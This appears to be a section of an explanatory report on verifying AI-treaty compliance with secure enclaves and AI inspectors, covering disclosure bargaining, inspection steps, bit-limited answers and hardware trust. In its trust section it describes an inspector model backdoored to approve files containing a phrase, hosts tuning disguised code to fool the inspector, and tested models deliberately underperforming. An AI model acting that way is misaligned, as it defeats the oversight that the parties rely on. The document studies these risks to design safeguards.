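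In their model, a seller has an invention worth ω, and only the seller knows this value. Working alone, the seller can earn a fraction α of it. A buyer's investment would bring in the full value, but the buyer can also steal whatever the seller discloses. Without protection, the seller therefore discloses nothing and earns αω, while the buyer earns nothing.

With an enclave, each side sends in an AI agent. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which has a spending limit, and the two bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. If either refuses, it deletes everything. The agents split the extra value equally, which gives the seller this share of the total:

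θ = (1 + α) / 2

If the invention is worth $100 million and the seller could earn $40 million alone, then α is 0.4, the buyer pays $70 million, and each side gains $30 million from the deal.

According to the main theorem, the seller will disclose everything and the sale will go ahead if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the enclave is secure enough for the value of the secret. To make theft harder, the parties can divide the secret among enclaves from several suppliers. The secret is then safe if it is worth no more than a threshold, which depends on how many suppliers would have to collude, how likely they are to get caught and how large the penalty is. If it is worth more, the seller discloses only part of it.

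Partial disclosure works badly for a treaty. A seller can hold back the best part of an invention and still make a deal, but a host that holds back its most valuable code prevents the inspector from checking that code. A rival's training methods might also be worth far more to a state than any penalty a supplier could face.

Stephenson and colleagues show that the arrangement tolerates fairly large mistakes by the agents. The spending limit caps the buyer's losses, and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. In an inspection, nothing similar limits the damage if an AI inspector wrongly accuses an honest state or clears one that is training a forbidden model.

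### An inspection from start to finish

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from markets to regulation. They argue that when two parties distrust each other and have no intermediary they both trust, a capable model can serve as one. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs, and the model keeps nothing between uses. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and may answer only "yes" or "no".

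An ordinary program can add up the computation used in a training run, as in a training replay, but a language model is useful when a rule calls for judgement about untidy material such as code and research notes. Cryptography could in principle let a model read encrypted files without an enclave, but Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the time required at hundreds of seconds per token.

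Suppose a treaty forbids training a model to hide its reasoning from people, and the inspector has to check the host's training code and research notes. Harack and colleagues propose doing such work in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The inspection might go like this:

1. The two sides agree on the inspector's model, its instructions and a small program that controls its output. Each side records hashes of all three.
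2. The host loads its files in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them and compares the training code with hashes that the host's machines recorded during the run, so the host can't substitute a cleaned-up version.
3. The inspector reads the files and decides whether any part of the training rewards a model for hiding its reasoning.
4. The output program releases one of two answers, "violation found" or "no violation found". A digital signature ties the answer to the agreed model and the loaded files.
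5. The operators wipe the memory and switch off the machine. The answer and the hashes survive, but the host's files and the inspector's notes on them do not.

Shumailov and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that Nvidia's H100 had no built-in way to guarantee that it retained no data, so operators would have to isolate it and cut the power between uses. They also imagined a purpose-built machine with the model permanently fixed in its hardware. The parties would X-ray the machine and compare the image with the blueprints. Its memory would be a type they could reliably erase, and a metal cage would block radio signals.

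Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both sides can inspect every byte of code and prove that it works correctly, which nobody can do with a human inspector. That holds for the small output program, but nobody can read a language model's billions of weights in the same way. In this design, people can therefore check most of what protects the host's secrets, but not the language model that the accuracy of the verdict depends on.

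### How much a short answer can reveal

An answer of n yes-or-no bits has 2^n possible values, so it can convey at most n bits of information, even if somebody has corrupted the inspector. If a treaty allows 1,000 inspections a year and each returns ten bits, the answers can convey at most 10,000 bits a year. Leaking the trillion-weight model at that rate would take 1.6 billion years, but a corrupted inspector could still send out forty learning-rate schedules of 250 bits each in the first year.

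An enclave protects much less without a limit on the output. Duddu and He found that models running in an enclave could still reveal private text in their answers, especially in response to questions designed to extract it. They trained the models to resist disclosing such text and used another model to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed too much. They also padded the answers to a fixed length so that response time would not reveal their original length. After these changes, they measured negligible leakage, and scores on general tests fell by less than six percentage points.

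The secrets in that experiment were items such as names and places in public texts, and software had listed them in advance. Listing every way to describe a training trick is harder. For a treaty, allowing only two answers is safer than allowing free text that another model has cleaned.

As with a training replay, a short answer protects an idea only if the questions are limited too. Even a one-bit answer can save a rival a lot of money. Suppose a rival is considering eight methods, knows that exactly one works, and would spend $20 million testing each. Testing them in random order until it found the one that works would take 4.5 tests and cost $90 million on average. If one answer tells the rival which four to look among, the average falls to 2.5 tests and $50 million, saving it $40 million. Stephenson and colleagues similarly argue that, during the Manhattan Project, merely confirming a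 controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

To choose safe questions, the parties can estimate how much each answer would reveal. The average information in a yes-or-no answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a "yes", as the inspector's side judges it beforehand. If the rival thinks it equally likely that the host does or doesn't use a certain method, asking about it yields one full bit. If the rival sees a 1 percent chance that the host has broken the treaty, asking about that yields about 0.08 bits on average, and they concern compliance.

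A question is safe if every complying host would answer it the same way. An inspector can therefore ask "Did any training run exceed the limit?" but not "Does the code use this legal method?" The limit must also stay the same from visit to visit, because an inspector who could change it would gradually find out the size of the host's largest run.

If the questions are fixed, a host could satisfy every one while doing something the treaty's drafters had meant to prevent. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who wants a forklift, gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, pays, and receives an elephant. The parties could add questions later, but each new one would need the same scrutiny, and a host could use its right to object to block the useful ones.

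### Can either side trust the inspector?

Attackers have broken enclave hardware before, and a state could put in far more effort than most of those attackers. Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough to protect commercial models but shouldn't be relied on to protect state secrets against a determined effort by a power like the United States or China. This is less reassuring under a treaty, where the likely attacker is one of those powers even when the secrets are commercial.

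Joint guards and constant monitoring at a neutral data centre would make physical tampering harder, but they wouldn't reveal a weakness already built into the chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of an advanced chip once it has been made, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

The inspector's model could also have a hidden backdoor. For example, one side might have trained it to approve any file that contains a certain phrase. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the parties have already checked the model for backdoors, which is a large assumption between rival states. The output program would still stop a corrupted model from sending more than the agreed number of bits, but it couldn't ensure that the verdict was correct.

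The parties could use several models from different developers. Suppose each model would miss a violation 20 percent of the time and accuse an honest host 5 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, three models would all miss a violation only 0.8 percent of the time, but at least one would accuse an honest host 14 percent of the time. In practice their errors would probably overlap, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

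Harack and colleagues also suggest "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test does what its maker claims and has no other purpose. They concede that these checks may never be perfect.

A host might instead try to fool a sound inspector. Both sides must know the model to agree on it, so the host could test disguised code on its own copy until some passed. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models make this easier. One remedy would be to agree on a dozen models and pick one at random after the host had committed to its files. Inspectors could use the hashes to check that the training code was genuine, but no such record exists for research notes, so the host could leave out an awkward memo.

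If the inspection includes testing a finished model, the model could mislead the inspector too, by deliberately performing below its ability. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

An honest host could still fail an inspection if the AI inspector makes mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand puzzles and asked it to check that no two connected points in a network had the same colour. It was right 35 percent of the time and approved only 14 percent of the correct solutions. An inspector with that record would fail most honest hosts. Far stronger models have appeared since Gemini 1.5 Flash was released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The parties would still need to measure an inspector's error rate on realistic code before relying on its verdict.

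### A verdict without reasons

A government that accuses another of cheating has to convince its own officials, its allies and perhaps its voters. If an AI inspector reports only "violation found", they have no reasons to examine. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and did so by measuring their neutrons with a radiation detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can independently validate such physical measurements, and argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen.

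The states could call in human assessors, as they could after a failed replay, but a slightly longer answer from the AI inspector might sometimes make that unnecessary. The inspector could identify one suspicious line in a million lines of code with 20 bits, far fewer than it takes to describe a learning-rate schedule. The host would then know which line to explain, although the other government couldn't judge the explanation without seeing that line.

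The parties could also repeat the inspection with a different model. If the host kept its files, hashes could show that they were unchanged, and the second model could read them without being given the first verdict. Two matching verdicts would be more persuasive than one, but a government that distrusts AI inspectors in general might not accept either.

### What exists in late 2026

Nvidia sells AI chips with enclave features, and large cloud companies rent out machines that have them. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks companies and regulators could use the approach widely now. But the participants were cooperating, whereas rival states might try to break the system.

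Duddu and He built their prototype with a single H100 and models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They trusted the chip makers and did not try to defend against every attack on the enclave itself. Researchers have begun to put language models in the roles that *NDAI Agreements* describes. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) uses one as the seller's agent to study whether such agents take the enclave's security into account.

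The full system for a treaty is still a proposal. In 2025 Harack and colleagues knew of no system that could keep a host's computations completely private and also prove what they were. In April 2026 Harack still expected a more robust version to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Someone also has to write the tests, and the parties have to agree on them, which may be the hardest part when a rule is vaguely worded. Baker and colleagues describe how to check models, data and code once those tests exist.

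Scher and Thiergart suggest that, until enclaves are ready, international inspectors could watch the host's researchers test their models. That would be better than relying on the host's own report, but human inspectors, unlike AI inspectors that can be erased, would remember what they saw.

| Part of the system | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enclaves on AI chips | On sale, but not trusted against a determined major power |
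| Running mutually inspected code on private data | Demonstrated by cooperating organisations |
| Signed proof of which model read which files and gave which answer | Working prototype with small models |
| Models that check and rewrite answers to prevent leaks | Working prototype, tested on public texts |
| Neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together | Proposed |
| AI inspector whose verdict rival states have agreed to accept | Proposed |
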